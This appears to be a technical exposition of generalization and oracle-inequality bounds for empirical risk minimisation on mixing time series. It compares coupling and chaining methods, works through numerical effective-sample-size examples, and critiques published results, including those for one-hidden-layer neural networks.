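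The mixing term also contains the factor $T/n$, which falls as $n$ grows, so increasing $n$ does not always raise the term. For $\beta(l)=0.9^l$ and the exponent $1/4$ of the regression case, the product of $T/n$ and $\beta(l)^{1/4}$ is largest at a spacing of about 38. At that spacing, the bound on the probability is far above 1 for any useful $\varepsilon_2$. All worthwhile choices therefore have wider spacings, where increasing $n$ does raise the term.

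With Berbee's exact copies, the theorem would not need the coupling condition, $C_Z$ or $\varepsilon_2$, and the second term of the failure probability would become $T\beta(M)$.

### Chaining on the dependent data

The other option dispenses with copies altogether. Rao carries it out for stationary reversible Markov chains with finitely many states. The measure of dependence is a number $\lambda<1$, the factor by which one step of the chain shrinks the part of a function that differs from its mean. A Bernstein inequality for such chains, due to Daniel Paulin, bounds the tail of each difference between two functions. Chaining then gives, for bounded functions and up to constants,

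$$\mathbb E\,\sup_{\theta}|\Delta(\theta)|\ \lesssim\ \frac{\gamma_2(\Theta)}{\sqrt{(1-\lambda)T}}+\frac{\gamma_1(\Theta)}{(1-\lambda)T}.$$

The distance in $\gamma_2$ is the root-mean-square difference between losses, and the distance in $\gamma_1$ is the largest difference.

The label that switches sign with probability 0.05 is a chain of this kind with $\lambda=0.9$. Its 10,000 observations are equivalent to 1,000 independent ones in this bound, up to the unspecified constants. With blocking, the equivalent number was 59 for a series with correlations of the same size. The spectral argument does not replace dependent observations with independent ones, so it does not need gaps between them.

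Beyond Markov chains, Hang and Steinwart (2015), in *A Bernstein-type Inequality for Some Mixing Processes and Dynamical Systems*, use a condition called $\mathcal C$-mixing. It limits the covariance between any variable determined by the past and a later value $h(Z_{t+l})$, but only for functions $h$ that are bounded and regular, for example Lipschitz. Suppose these covariances decay like $e^{-bl}$. If $h$ has mean zero, variance at most $\sigma^2$ and absolute value at most $B$, then for large enough $T$

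$$\mathbb P\Bigl(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^Th(Z_t)\ge\varepsilon\Bigr)\le2\exp\left(-\frac{T\varepsilon^2}{8(\log T)^2(\sigma^2+\varepsilon B/3)}\right).$$

Bernstein's inequality for independent data has 2 in place of $8(\log T)^2$, so $T$ dependent observations count as $T/(4(\log T)^2)$ independent ones, or about 29 for $T=10{,}000$.

The decay rate $b$ does not appear in the exponent because it enters through the smallest permitted $T$, which is at least $e^{3/b}$. The coin autoregression has $b=\log2$, and the inequality for its mean applies from about 76 observations, even though the series is not $\alpha$-mixing. For the label that switches with probability 0.05, $b$ is only 0.105, and the inequality applies only with more than two trillion observations.

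The inequality applies to one function $h$, but chaining requires it for the difference between every two predictors. The threshold also grows with the ratio of the Lipschitz constant of $h$ to $B$. For linear functions on a bounded set, this ratio stays bounded because both numbers shrink in proportion as the predictors approach each other. It does not stay bounded for a class whose members can differ by small but steep wiggles.

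Under $\alpha$-mixing with geometric decay there is a sharper inequality, the one from 2009 that already served for finite classes. In the form that Hang and Steinwart quote, the probability is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{C\,T\varepsilon^2}{v^2+\varepsilon B(\log T)^2+B^2/T}\right),\qquad v^2=\sigma^2+2\sum_{l\ge1}|\mathrm{Cov}(h(Z_0),h(Z_l))|.$$

The logarithm no longer multiplies the variance. If the correlation at lag $l$ is $0.9^l$, the sum $v^2$ is $19\sigma^2$, so for small deviations 10,000 observations are equivalent to a constant times 526 independent ones. This agrees with the variance of the mean.

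Substituting this inequality into the chain gives a gap of order $\sqrt{p/T}+p(\log T)^2/T$ for $p$ parameters and bounded losses that are Lipschitz in the parameters. $\alpha$-mixing with geometric decay therefore gives a uniform bound over an infinite class, even though $\alpha$-mixing does not allow us to replace dependent blocks with independent ones.

*Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (Zaytsev, Koldasbayeva and Serov, 2026) uses both kinds of effective sample size in one result, which estimates a risk by reweighting observations from another distribution. For one fixed function, it applies the 2009 inequality, with an effective sample size based on the long-run variance. For an error that involves a whole space of functions, it uses Berbee's coupling, with an effective sample size of order $T/\log T$. The variance-based size is valid only if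 $T/(\log T)^4$ exceeds a constant that depends on the process and the confidence level. This ratio is 1.4 for 10,000 observations and 27 for a million, so the condition may well fail at moderate sample sizes.

A more basic limitation of direct chaining is that it needs an exponentially small tail bound for each link, because level $k$ has up to $2^{2^{k+1}}$ links. If the mixing coefficients decay only polynomially, the probability of a large deviation can also fall only polynomially, even for a single function, and the union bound over links is then too large to be useful. Unbounded losses cause the same difficulty for the inequalities above. Coupling before chaining avoids this difficulty because all the chaining then uses independent data.

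Pouzo (2024), in *Maximal Inequalities for Empirical Processes under General Mixing Conditions*, combines coupling and chaining more closely, and obtains a bound for any rate of mixing. The method does use independent copies, but it makes new ones for every level of the chain, with a block length that depends on the level. At level $k$ the block length is the smallest admissible $q$ with

$$\tfrac12\,\theta(q)\,T\le q\,2^{k+1},$$

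where $\theta(q)$ measures the dependence at lag $q$. Coarse levels have few links, but these are long, so a coupling error there would be costly and the blocks must be long as well. At fine levels the functions being compared are almost equal, so cruder copies are good enough.

The measure $\theta(q)$ is the larger of a $\tau$-coefficient whose test functions are adapted to the class of predictors and a weak form of $\alpha$ restricted to events of the type "the value exceeds a threshold". For smooth predictors, $\theta(q)$ can be small when $\beta$ is not, as in autoregressions with discrete noise.

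The result bounds the expected largest difference between the gaps of two functions. Up to a constant, it is the complexity of the class divided by $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is now a number that follows from the decay of $\theta$. If the dependence ends after $m$ steps, $n$ is of order $T/m$. Suppose instead that $\theta(l)=(1+l)^{-m}$ and the functions have finite moments of order $r>2$. For $m>r/(r-2)$ the effective sample size is a constant fraction of $T$. For slower decay, Pouzo obtains

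$$n\asymp T^{\,2m(r-1)/(r(m+1))}.$$

With $m=1/2$ and four moments, a million observations count as about a thousand, again up to constants. As $r$ grows, $1/\sqrt n$ approaches $T^{-m/(1+m)}$, which is Yu's rate for bounded functions. The result assumes only $r$ moments, whereas Amorino and colleagues assume exponential tails, but it bounds only an expectation. Markov's inequality turns it into a bound that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. That bound grows like $1/\delta$ as $\delta$ shrinks, while the complexity terms in their theorem grow like a power of $\log(1/\delta)$.

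## A prediction bound for nonlinear regression

The concentration theorem of Amorino and colleagues covers any loss that satisfies its increment and coupling conditions. For regression with squared loss, they derive both conditions from two simpler ones on the data and the predictors, C.1 and C.2, and obtain an oracle inequality for the empirical risk minimiser (ERM).

### The two conditions

Write $\|V\|_{\psi_2}$ for the scale of a sub-Gaussian variable $V$, as defined earlier with $\alpha=2$. Condition C.1 asks for a distance $d_\Theta$ between parameters and a constant $C_1$ such that

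$$\|f_{\theta_1}(X_t)-f_{\theta_2}(X_t)\|_{\psi_2}\le C_1\,d_\Theta(\theta_1,\theta_2),\qquad \|Y_t\|_{\psi_2}\le C_1,\qquad \Bigl\|\sup_{\theta}|f_\theta(X_t)|\Bigr\|_{\psi_2}\le C_1 .$$

The target and the largest prediction in the class must therefore be sub-Gaussian, and predictors with similar parameters must make similar predictions.

Condition C.2 asks for a distance $d_{\mathcal X}$ between inputs, under which the input space is complete and separable, with

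$$|f_\theta(x_1)-f_\theta(x_2)|\le d_{\mathcal X}(x_1,x_2)\quad\text{for every }\theta,$$

and $\|d_{\mathcal X}(X_t,x)\|_{\psi_2}<C_2$ for some fixed $x$. If all predictors are Lipschitz with the same constant, multiplying the usual distance by that constant gives a suitable $d_{\mathcal X}$. Regression trees do not satisfy C.2 under the usual distances because their predictions jump at the split points.

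The Gaussian autoregression $U_t=0.9\,U_{t-1}+W_t$ with predictors $f_\theta(x)=\theta x$ and $|\theta|\le1$ meets conditions C.1 and C.2. A Gaussian variable with variance $v$ has scale $\sqrt{8v/3}$, which is 3.75 for $v=5.26$. If both distances are absolute differences, C.1 holds with $C_1=3.75$ and C.2 holds with any $C_2>3.75$.

The supremum in C.1 can make $C_1$ grow with the number of inputs $d$. For linear predictors $\theta'x$ with $\|\theta\|\le A$ and independent inputs with variance 1, the largest prediction is $A\|X_t\|$, whose root mean square is $A\sqrt d$, so $C_1$ is at least $A\sqrt d$. Amorino and colleagues state that $C_1$ does not depend on $d$ and give linear predictors with sub-Gaussian inputs as an example, but their calculation covers the differences between predictors and not the supremum.

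### From the conditions to the theorem

Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the predictions of two parameters at time $t$. Their squared losses differ by

$$(Y_t-f_1)^2-(Y_t-f_2)^2=(f_1-f_2)(f_1+f_2-2Y_t).$$

Under C.1, both factors are sub-Gaussian, the first with scale at most $C_1d_\Theta(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ and the second with scale at most $4C_1$. Their product has heavier tails. For variables $U$ and $V$ with scales $a$ and $b$, the product $|UV|/(ab)$ is at most $U^2/(2a^2)+V^2/(2b^2)$, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

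$$\mathbb E\,e^{|UV|/(ab)}\le\bigl(\mathbb E\,e^{U^2/a^2}\bigr)^{1/2}\bigl(\mathbb E\,e^{V^2/b^2}\bigr)^{1/2}\le2 .$$

The product is thus sub-exponential with scale at most $ab$, which here equals $4C_1^2\,d_\Theta(\theta_1,\theta_2)$. The loss of a single predictor is at most $2Y_t^2+2f_\theta(X_t)^2$ and has scale at most $4C_1^2$. Subtracting the means raises these scales by a factor of at most 2.44. The increment condition therefore holds with $\alpha=1$, and Amorino and colleagues take $C_\Theta=16C_1^2$.

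For the coupling condition, let $e_\theta$ be the forecast error on the data and $e_\theta^*$ the error on the independent copy. The difference of the squared errors is $(e_\theta-e_\theta^*)(e_\theta+e_\theta^*)$. By C.2, the first factor is at most $|Y_t-Y_t^*|+d_{\mathcal X}(X_t,X_t^*)$ in absolute value, whatever $\theta$ is. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\mathbb E\,\sup_\theta|e_\theta^2-e_\theta^{*2}|\le4C_1\Bigl(\mathbb E\bigl(|Y_t-Y_t^*|+d_{\mathcal X}(X_t,X_t^*)\bigr)^2\Bigr)^{1/2}.$$

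Amorino and colleagues use the larger constant $12C_1$. The root mean square on the right corresponds to $r=2$ in the theorem, which also requires a moment of order $r+s$ for some $s>0$. Sub-Gaussian distances have moments of every order, and Amorino and colleagues choose $s=2$. The mixing coefficient therefore has the exponent $s/(r(r+s))=1/4$.

The supremum in C.1 has to be sub-Gaussian only for the coupling condition. For the increment condition, it is enough to bound the scale of each prediction separately by a common constant, which for linear predictors does not grow with $d$. A more careful statement could therefore include the factor $\sqrt d$ only in the term that comes from dependence.

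### The bound and the effective sample size

Proposition 3.1 of the paper assumes C.1, C.2 and $\beta(l)\le l^{-\zeta}$ for some $\zeta>4$. With

$$n=\lceil T^{\eta}\rceil,\qquad \eta=\frac{\zeta-4}{\zeta+2},$$

the ERM satisfies

$$R(\hat\theta)-\inf_{\theta\in\Theta}R(\theta)<C\Bigl(q_n^{1/2}\,\gamma_2(\Theta)+q_n\,\gamma_1(\Theta)+n^{-1/2}\Bigr),\qquad q_n=(\log n)/n,$$

with probability at least $1-13/n$. For a fixed class, the bound is of order $\sqrt{\log n/n}$, the classical rate with $n$ in place of $T$.

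To see where $\eta$ comes from, set both deviation parameters of the theorem through a single number $\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon_1=\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon_2=\beta(M)^{1/4}e^{\varepsilon}$, where $M$ is about $T/n$. The two parts of the failure probability then add up to

$$5\,\frac Tn\,e^{-\varepsilon}+8\,\frac Tn\,e^{-\varepsilon}=13\,\frac Tn\,e^{-\varepsilon}.$$

Choosing $\varepsilon=\log T$ makes this $13/n$. It also makes the coupling remainder $\varepsilon_2$ equal to $T\beta(M)^{1/4}$, which should be no larger than $1/\sqrt n$. With $n=T^\eta$ and $\beta(M)\le M^{-\zeta}$, equating the two gives

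$$T\cdot T^{-\zeta(1-\eta)/4}=T^{-\eta/2},$$

so $4-\zeta(1-\eta)=-2\eta$, and solving for $\eta$ gives the formula above. The condition $\zeta>4$ is necessary in this argument because the remainder is $T$ times a quarter power of $\beta$. If $\zeta$ were 4 or less, even a spacing of order $T$ would not make it small.

For $T=10{,}000$ the formula gives the following.

| Decay of $\beta(l)$ | $\eta$ | $n$ | $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ | Confidence $1-13/n$ | Limit on $\beta(2)$ |
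|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $l^{-5}$ | 0.14 | 4 | 0.59 | none | 0.031 |
| $l^{-8}$ | 0.40 | 40 | 0.30 | 67.5% | 0.0039 |
| $l^{-10}$ | 0.50 | 100 | 0.21 | 87% | 0.00098 |
| $l^{-22}$ | 0.75 | 1,000 | 0.083 | 98.7% | 0.00000024 |
| $0.9^{l}$ | – | 23 | 0.37 | 43% | 0.81 |

With $\zeta=5$ there is no guarantee until $13/n$ falls below 1, which requires $T$ to exceed $13^7$, or about 63 million observations. For 95% confidence, $n$ must be at least 260, which requires 67,600 observations for $\zeta=10$ and about 1,660 for $\zeta=22$.

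Amorino and colleagues call their mixing condition, $\beta(l)\le l^{-\zeta}$, fairly weak because it allows polynomial decay where related papers assume geometric decay. It is weaker at long lags, but its constant of one makes it strict at short lags. With $\zeta=10$, observations two steps apart must be nearly independent, as the last column shows. In the Gaussian autoregression with coefficient 0.9, values two steps apart have the same sign with probability 0.80 instead of 0.50, so $\beta(2)$ is at least 0.30.

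A larger constant would admit such series, but if $\beta(l)\le A\,l^{-\zeta}$, the coupling remainder grows by a factor of $A^{1/4}$. For $0.9^l$ to stay below $A\,l^{-10}$ at every lag, $A$ must be about $2.7\times10^{15}$, which makes the factor about 7,200.

Using the geometric decay directly is better. For $\beta(l)=0.9^l$, the requirement is $T\cdot0.9^{M/4}\le1/\sqrt n$ with $M=\lfloor T/(n+1)\rfloor$. The largest $n$ that meets it is 23 for $T=10{,}000$, with a spacing of 416, and about 1,500 for a million observations. In general, the spacing only has to grow like $\log T$, so $n$ is of order $T/\log T$. A geometrically mixing series therefore eventually does better than a series with any of the polynomial rates in the table, but with a coefficient of 0.9, 10,000 observations are too few for this.

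### The unspecified constant

Amorino and colleagues do not give $C$ explicitly, although they say the constants of the main theorem can be recovered from the proofs. $C$ depends on $C_1$, $C_2$ and $\zeta$. Part of the dependence on $\zeta$ comes from writing $\log n$ where the proof has $\log T=\log n/\eta$. For $\zeta=5$, $C$ absorbs a factor of $\sqrt7$ from the first term and 7 from the second.

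In the proof, the coefficient of $\gamma_2(\Theta)\sqrt{\log T/n}$ is the product of 2 from the basic inequality, 8 from the chaining step, $16C_1^2$ from the increment condition, and a constant larger than 1 from the inequality for sums of sub-exponential variables. It is therefore larger than $256\,C_1^2$.

For the autoregression with $|\theta|\le1$, $C_1^2$ is 14.0 and $\gamma_2$ is at least 1, so at $n=23$ the first term of the bound alone exceeds 2,000. The worst predictor in this class, $\theta=-1$, has an excess risk of only 19. The proposition establishes a rate of convergence, but with these constants its bound is too large to be useful for 10,000 observations.

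### What the proof loses

Part of the gap between $n$ and $T$ comes from the proof rather than the dependence, and one source is Markov's inequality. The coupling lemma bounds the mean difference between the losses on the data and on the copies by a multiple of $\beta(M)^{1/4}$. Markov's inequality turns this into a bound that holds except with probability of order $1/n$, but the new bound is larger by a factor of $n$. The union bound over subsequences contributes another factor of $T/n$, so the total factor is $T$.

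The coupling step does not require the second factor, so we can drop it. The remainder is then $n\,\beta(M)^{1/4}$, and the same calculation as before gives $\eta=\zeta/(\zeta+6)$. This is positive for every $\zeta>0$, so the condition $\zeta>4$ is no longer needed.

Another loss comes from the choice $s=2$. As $s$ grows, the exponent $s/(2(2+s))$ of the mixing coefficient rises from $1/4$ towards $1/2$. Repeating the calculation with $1/2$, and keeping the factor $T$, gives

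$$\eta\to\frac{\zeta-2}{\zeta+1}.$$

Amorino and colleagues do not state this limit, which no finite $s$ attains. The moment bound in $C_{\mathcal Z}$ grows like $\sqrt{s+2}$. The version of the coupling lemma that uses the whole tail of the distance gives the same exponent, up to logarithmic factors.

With Berbee's exact copies, which Barrera and Gobet use, the exchange adds at most $T\beta(M)$ to the failure probability. Keeping this term of order $1/n$ gives the exponent $\eta=(\zeta-1)/(\zeta+1)$, which is positive for $\zeta>1$. Barrera and Gobet also restrict polynomial decay to exponents above 1. For bounded losses and classes of finite VC dimension, *Nonparametric risk bounds for time-series forecasting* (McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish, 2016) uses blocking to obtain effective sample sizes of $T^{\kappa/(1+\kappa)}$ for any $\kappa<(\zeta-1)/2$, so the exponent $\kappa/(1+\kappa)$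 can be arbitrarily close to $\eta$.

The next table shows the effective sample size for $T=10{,}000$ when each change is made separately. The polynomial rows give $T^\eta$, which leaves out the effect of rounding the spacing.

| Decay of $\beta(l)$ | Proposition 3.1 | Without the factor $T/n$ | $s\to\infty$ | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $l^{-5}$ | 4 | 66 | 100 | 464 |
| $l^{-10}$ | 100 | 316 | 811 | 1,874 |
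| $l^{-22}$ | 1,000 | 1,390 | 3,008 | 4,489 |
| $0.9^{l}$ | 23 | 45 | 46 | 76 |

Exact copies give the largest $n$ in every row and make C.2 and the sub-Gaussian supremum unnecessary. For the slowest decay, they increase $n$ more than a hundredfold, which suggests that the entry of 4 is a poor measure of how much a forecaster can learn from such a series.

### Other guarantees for dependent data

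Barrera and Gobet study least squares under assumptions that are stronger than C.1 and C.2 in requiring bounded functions, but weaker in allowing discontinuous functions and non-stationary data. Each time $t$ may have its own regression function, and the ERM then approximates all of them at once. One motivation is financial risk calculation, where a Markov chain simulates rare scenarios and a regression estimates the losses in them. The simulated inputs are neither independent nor stationary, but they mix fast enough for the theory to apply. Barrera and Gobet report a rate of roughly $\log n/n$ for the squared loss, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ from McDiarmid's inequality. The improvement is specific to the squared loss, and the basic inequality with a uniform bound, as in Proposition 3.1, cannot give this rate.

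Classification needs a different treatment because its loss jumps from 0 to 1. In *Risk Minimization for Time Series Binary Choice with Variable Selection*, Jiang and Tanner (2010) predict a binary outcome using linear rules that select from a possibly large set of candidate variables, including past outcomes. They consider the ERM and a Gibbs posterior, a probability distribution over rules that favours those with low empirical risk. Unlike an ordinary Bayesian posterior, the Gibbs posterior does not need a likelihood, so there is no probability model to misspecify. Jiang (2009) remarks that the same uniform deviation probability governs both methods. Jiang and Tanner prove near-optimal performance within this class of rules under strong mixing ($\alpha$-mixing). According to Amorino and colleagues, however, the result requires the mixing coefficients to decay geometrically and $T$ to be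 sufficiently large, without specifying how large.

How much of the sample survives under geometric strong mixing depends heavily on the inequality. Zou, Li and Xu (2009), in *The generalization performance of ERM algorithm with strongly mixing observations*, assume bounded losses and $\alpha(l)\le A\exp(-c\,l^{b})$. They start from an older Bernstein-type inequality, whose effective number of observations is

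$$n=\Bigl\lfloor T\,\bigl\lceil(8T/c)^{1/(b+1)}\bigr\rceil^{-1}\Bigr\rfloor .$$

For $b=1$, this grows only like $\sqrt T$. With decay at the rate $0.9^l$, it is 11 for 10,000 observations and 114 for a million, while the argument of Amorino and colleagues gives 23 and about 1,500. Zou and colleagues bound the relative gap $(R(\theta)-R_T(\theta))/\sqrt{R(\theta)}$. Unlike a bound on the absolute gap, this uses the fact that a predictor with a small risk also has a small fluctuation.

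### Forecasting rules with an unlimited memory

Proposition 3.1 covers predictors with a fixed set of inputs. Many forecasting rules in economics instead update the last forecast when a new value arrives. Brownlees and Llorens-Terrazas (2021), in *Empirical Risk Minimization for Time Series*, study rules of the form

$$f_t=a_0+a_1Y_{t-1}+b\,f_{t-1},$$

in which the three coefficients may change with the range, or regime, in which $Y_{t-1}$ falls. The class includes the forecasting formulas of simple ARMA and GARCH models. Because $f_{t-1}$ contains $f_{t-2}$ and so on, each forecast depends on the whole past. The usual argument that a function of finitely many mixing observations is itself mixing then fails.

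Brownlees and Llorens-Terrazas avoid this problem by making the forecast part of a Markov chain. They assume that a hidden Markov process drives the data, with noise that has a density. The chain consists of the hidden state, the current forecast, and a third variable that limits how far the forecasts of nearby parameters can drift apart. They show that this chain is geometrically ergodic, with the same constants for all parameters in the class. They therefore prove geometric mixing rather than assuming it for the observed series. The main requirement on the rules is that $b$ stays below a fixed number smaller than 1, so that the influence of old forecasts dies out.

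For all sufficiently large $T$, their oracle inequality bounds the excess risk by

$$47\,\sigma\,\sqrt{p\,(\log T)/T}$$

with probability at least $1-1/\log T$, up to a smaller term. The risk here is the average expected loss over a future stretch proportional to $T$, given the observed past. The constant $\sigma^2$ is an upper bound on the long-run variance of the losses, the variance that includes their correlations over time.

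This inequality has the full $T$ under the square root, where Proposition 3.1 has $T^\eta$. The proof uses a concentration inequality for strongly mixing series instead of replacing the data with independent copies, so dependence enters through $\sigma$ and through the sample size from which the bound holds. With three parameters, the margin is $2.5\,\sigma$ for 10,000 observations and $0.30\,\sigma$ for a million. The stated confidence is low. It is 89% for 10,000 observations and would reach 95% only at about 485 million. Brownlees and Llorens-Terrazas note that both the probability and the constant 47 could be sharpened.

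The theorem's moment assumptions are weaker than the sub-Gaussian assumption in C.1, but they limit the size of the class. The noise must have at least 12 finite moments, and with exactly 12 the theorem allows only one regime. Three regimes require more than 22 finite moments.

The choice of loss is also wider, and includes the squared error and a loss for volatility forecasts that corresponds to the Gaussian likelihood of a GARCH model. With the second loss, the ERM is the standard GARCH(1,1) estimator. If the returns actually come from a stochastic volatility model, in which volatility has its own random shocks, the GARCH equation is wrong, but the estimator still forecasts asymptotically as well as the best rule of the GARCH form.

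### Bounds computed for economic series

McDonald and colleagues went further than stating rates and computed risk bounds for actual data. They use blocking, with $n$ kept blocks of length $M$, and predictors that look back $d$ steps. In place of bounded losses, they assume a number $Q$ that is at least the root mean square loss of every predictor in the class. With probability at least $1-\delta$, their bound is

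$$R(f)\le R_T(f)+Q\,e^2\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal E\,(4-\log\mathcal E)}2},\qquad \mathcal E=\frac4n\Bigl(\log G+\log\frac8{\delta'}\Bigr),$$

where $\delta'=\delta-2n\,\beta(M-d)$. The growth function $G$ measures complexity. For autoregressions with $d$ lags it is at most $(2eT/(d+1))^{d+1}$. For rules with an unlimited memory, they cut the memory off after $d$ steps and add a term for the difference.

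The first application uses daily returns on IBM shares from January 1962 to October 2011. McDonald and colleagues drop 688 of the 12,541 observations because the return is zero. They forecast the logarithm of the squared return, a measure of volatility, and use the absolute error as the loss. They compare a stochastic volatility model with a second-order autoregression and with the overall mean. A histogram estimate gives $\beta(8)=0.017$, and they take the coefficient to be zero beyond lag 8. With $M=11$ this leaves 538 blocks. They set $Q=2.22$, the standard deviation of the observation noise in the volatility model.

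| Model | Training error | Published 95% bound | Bound without the factor $e^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic volatility | 1.44 | 15.92 | about 3.4 |
| Second-order autoregression | 1.49 | 15.00 | about 3.3 |
| Overall mean | 1.51 | 12.63 | about 3.0 |

The last column corrects an algebraic slip in the bound of McDonald and colleagues, who solve an equation from their main theorem for the size of the deviation. The solution is $\sqrt{\mathcal E(4-\log\mathcal E)/2}$, without the factor $e^2\approx7.4$ that appears in the published formula.

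Even the corrected bounds give no new information about the risk. The assumption about $Q$ already implies that every predictor has a risk of at most 2.22, apart from the memory cut-off in the volatility model, because a mean is never larger than the corresponding root mean square. All three bounds are higher than 2.22.

The figure of 538 blocks is also doubtful. The hidden state in the fitted volatility model has autocorrelation 0.996 at a lag of one day and still 0.96 at 11 days. A single day's return is a very noisy measure of that state, so a histogram of a few neighbouring values can easily miss the dependence. If $\beta(l)$ decayed like $0.996^l$, keeping the substitution error below 5% would leave about four blocks.

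McDonald and colleagues propose choosing the model with the lowest bound, which here is the overall mean. The volatility model scores much better on the Akaike information criterion, a standard measure that weighs fit against the number of parameters, but they conclude that its 5% advantage in training error may be the result of overfitting. The bounds cannot show whether it is. The mean has the lowest bound because its complexity penalty is smaller, and with bounds this loose the penalties outweigh any plausible difference in risk.

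The second application fits a real business cycle model, a standard macroeconomic model, to 245 quarterly observations of US output, consumption, investment and hours worked from 1948 to 2010. McDonald and colleagues estimate $\beta(4)$ as zero and get an effective sample size of about 25 for a model with 11 parameters. The published bound is 2.29, about 50 times the training error of 0.046, although they describe it as three orders of magnitude larger. Removing the factor $e^2$ brings the bound below 0.5. The assumed $Q$ is 0.1, so here too the assumption alone gives a better bound than the data do.

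## Networks with one hidden layer of fixed width

A neural network with one hidden layer forms $K$ linear combinations of its $d$ inputs, applies a fixed function $\sigma$ to each, and adds the results with weights:

$$f_\theta(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\psi_k\,\sigma(w_k'x).$$

The function $\sigma$ is the activation, each of the $K$ terms is a hidden unit, and $K$ is the width. The parameter $\theta$ consists of the hidden weights $w_1,\dots,w_K$, which are vectors of length $d$, and the output weights $\psi_1,\dots,\psi_K$, for a total of $p=K(d+1)$ parameters, or 55 for ten inputs and five hidden units. Two common activations are the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\sigma(u)=\max(0,u)$, and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped curve that rises from $-1$ to 1.

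Amorino and colleagues apply Proposition 3.1 to this class. Their Corollary 3.1 assumes that the target and the inputs are sub-Gaussian, that $\sigma$ is Lipschitz with $\sigma(0)=0$, and that $\Theta$ is closed and bounded. Under the mixing condition of that proposition, and with the same $n$ and $q_n=(\log n)/n$, the ERM satisfies for every $T\ge8$

$$R(\hat\theta)-\inf_{\theta\in\Theta}R(\theta)\le C\Bigl((d\,q_n)^{1/2}+d\,q_n+\bigl((\log d)/n\bigr)^{1/2}\Bigr)$$

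with probability at least $1-13/n$. The comparison is with the best network of the same width. That network is never unique, because reordering the hidden units leaves the predictions unchanged, but this does no harm in a bound that concerns only predictions.

### Checking the conditions

Suppose that $|\psi_k|\le A$ and $\|w_k\|\le A$ for every unit $k$, that $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of $\sigma$, and that $v'X_t$ has sub-Gaussian scale at most $c_X$ for every vector $v$ of length 1. For independent standard normal inputs, $c_X$ is 1.63 for every $d$.

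Condition C.1 first requires similar parameters to give similar predictions. The difference between two networks is

$$f_\theta(x)-f_{\bar\theta}(x)=\sum_{k}\psi_k\bigl[\sigma(w_k'x)-\sigma(\bar w_k'x)\bigr]+\sum_{k}(\psi_k-\bar\psi_k)\,\sigma(\bar w_k'x).$$

The first sum has scale at most $LAc_X\sum_k\|w_k-\bar w_k\|$. In the second, $\sigma(0)=0$ implies $|\sigma(u)|\le L|u|$, so each activation has scale at most $LAc_X$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the scale of the whole difference by $\sqrt{2K}\,LAc_X\,\|\theta-\bar\theta\|$. Amorino and colleagues obtain a valid but larger constant, proportional to $K+1$ instead of $\sqrt{2K}$.

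C.1 also requires a tail bound for the largest prediction in the class. Here the proof has a gap, which remains in the version with 2026 references. It shows that each network separately has scale at most a constant times $KLA^2c_X$, but the condition concerns the supremum over all networks. A fixed network has the same hidden weights for every input, whereas in the supremum the weights may depend on the input. With ReLU units, we can point every $w_k$ in the direction of $X_t$ and set every $\psi_k$ to $A$, which gives

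$$\sup_{\theta\in\Theta}|f_\theta(X_t)|=KA^2\,\|X_t\|.$$

The length of $X_t$ grows like $\sqrt d$. For independent standard normal inputs its scale is 3.9 when $d=10$ and 38 when $d=1{,}000$.

Bounding the sum of each unit's absolute hidden weights nearly removes this growth. If that sum is at most $A$, the supremum is $KA^2$ times the largest absolute input. For $d$ standard normal inputs, the largest absolute input has scale at most $1.63\sqrt{\log_2(2d)}$, or 5.4 for a thousand inputs. The class is smaller than under a bound of $A$ on the Euclidean length, because a vector of Euclidean length $A$ can have absolute weights that add up to $A\sqrt d$.

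The same distinction matters for condition C.2, which requires predictions to change little when the inputs change little. Under Euclidean bounds,

$$|f_\theta(x_1)-f_\theta(x_2)|\le KLA^2\,\|x_1-x_2\|.$$

Amorino and colleagues use the largest coordinate of $x_1-x_2$ in place of its length. This is correct if $A$ bounds the sum of the absolute weights, but they introduce $A$ as a bound on the Euclidean length of the weight vector. With that bound, the constant $C_2$ also grows like $\sqrt d$.

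The two constants matter together only in the coupling step, where they are multiplied. For ReLU networks with Euclidean bounds, the last term of the corollary should therefore be of order $d/\sqrt n$ instead of $\sqrt{\log d/n}$. With bounds on the sums of absolute weights, it is of order $\log d/\sqrt n$. The first two terms can keep their dependence on $d$, because the increment condition depends only on the scale of each network separately. However, Proposition 3.1 as stated uses a single constant $C_1$ for both the coupling step and the increment condition, so applying it directly would add a further factor of $d$ to the first two terms as well.

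Bounded activations avoid the problem with the supremum. With tanh units, for example, no prediction exceeds $KA$ in absolute value. Two predictions of the same network then differ by at most $2KA$, and capping the distance between inputs at this value makes $C_2$ independent of $d$ as well. The last term becomes $1/\sqrt n$. Using Berbee's exact copies would also fix the result for ReLU networks.

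The parameter set $\Theta$ lies in a ball of radius $A\sqrt{2K}$ in $p$ dimensions, so the entropy integral gives $\gamma_2(\Theta)$ of order $A\sqrt{Kp}$ and $\gamma_1(\Theta)$ of order $A\sqrt K\,p$. With $K$ and $A$ fixed, these give the factors $\sqrt d$ and $d$ in the first two terms.

### Activations and missing intercepts

The condition $\sigma(0)=0$ holds for ReLU and tanh but not for the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-u})$, which equals 1/2 at zero, though Amorino and colleagues list it among the classic choices. They use the condition only to bound the activations in the proof. The logistic function never exceeds 1, so a version of the result with different constants holds for it.

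The missing intercepts restrict the class more. Every network of this form with $\sigma(0)=0$ predicts 0 when all inputs are 0. With a single input, a ReLU network of any width reduces to $a|x|+bx$, because each unit's slope can change only at zero.

If the regression function is $f^*(x)=x^2$ and the input is standard normal, networks without intercepts cannot approximate $f^*$ arbitrarily well, however many hidden units they have. The best such ReLU network is about $1.6\,|x|$, and its mean squared distance from $f^*$ is $3-8/\pi\approx0.45$. Tanh networks without intercepts are odd functions, meaning that $f(-x)=-f(x)$, so the best one predicts 0 everywhere and its mean squared distance is 3.

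Adding the constant 1 to the inputs solves this problem by giving each hidden unit its own intercept. A hidden unit that puts weight only on the constant acts as an intercept for the output. A constant is sub-Gaussian and leaves the mixing coefficients unchanged, so the corollary still applies, where $d$ includes the extra input.

### What the constant hides

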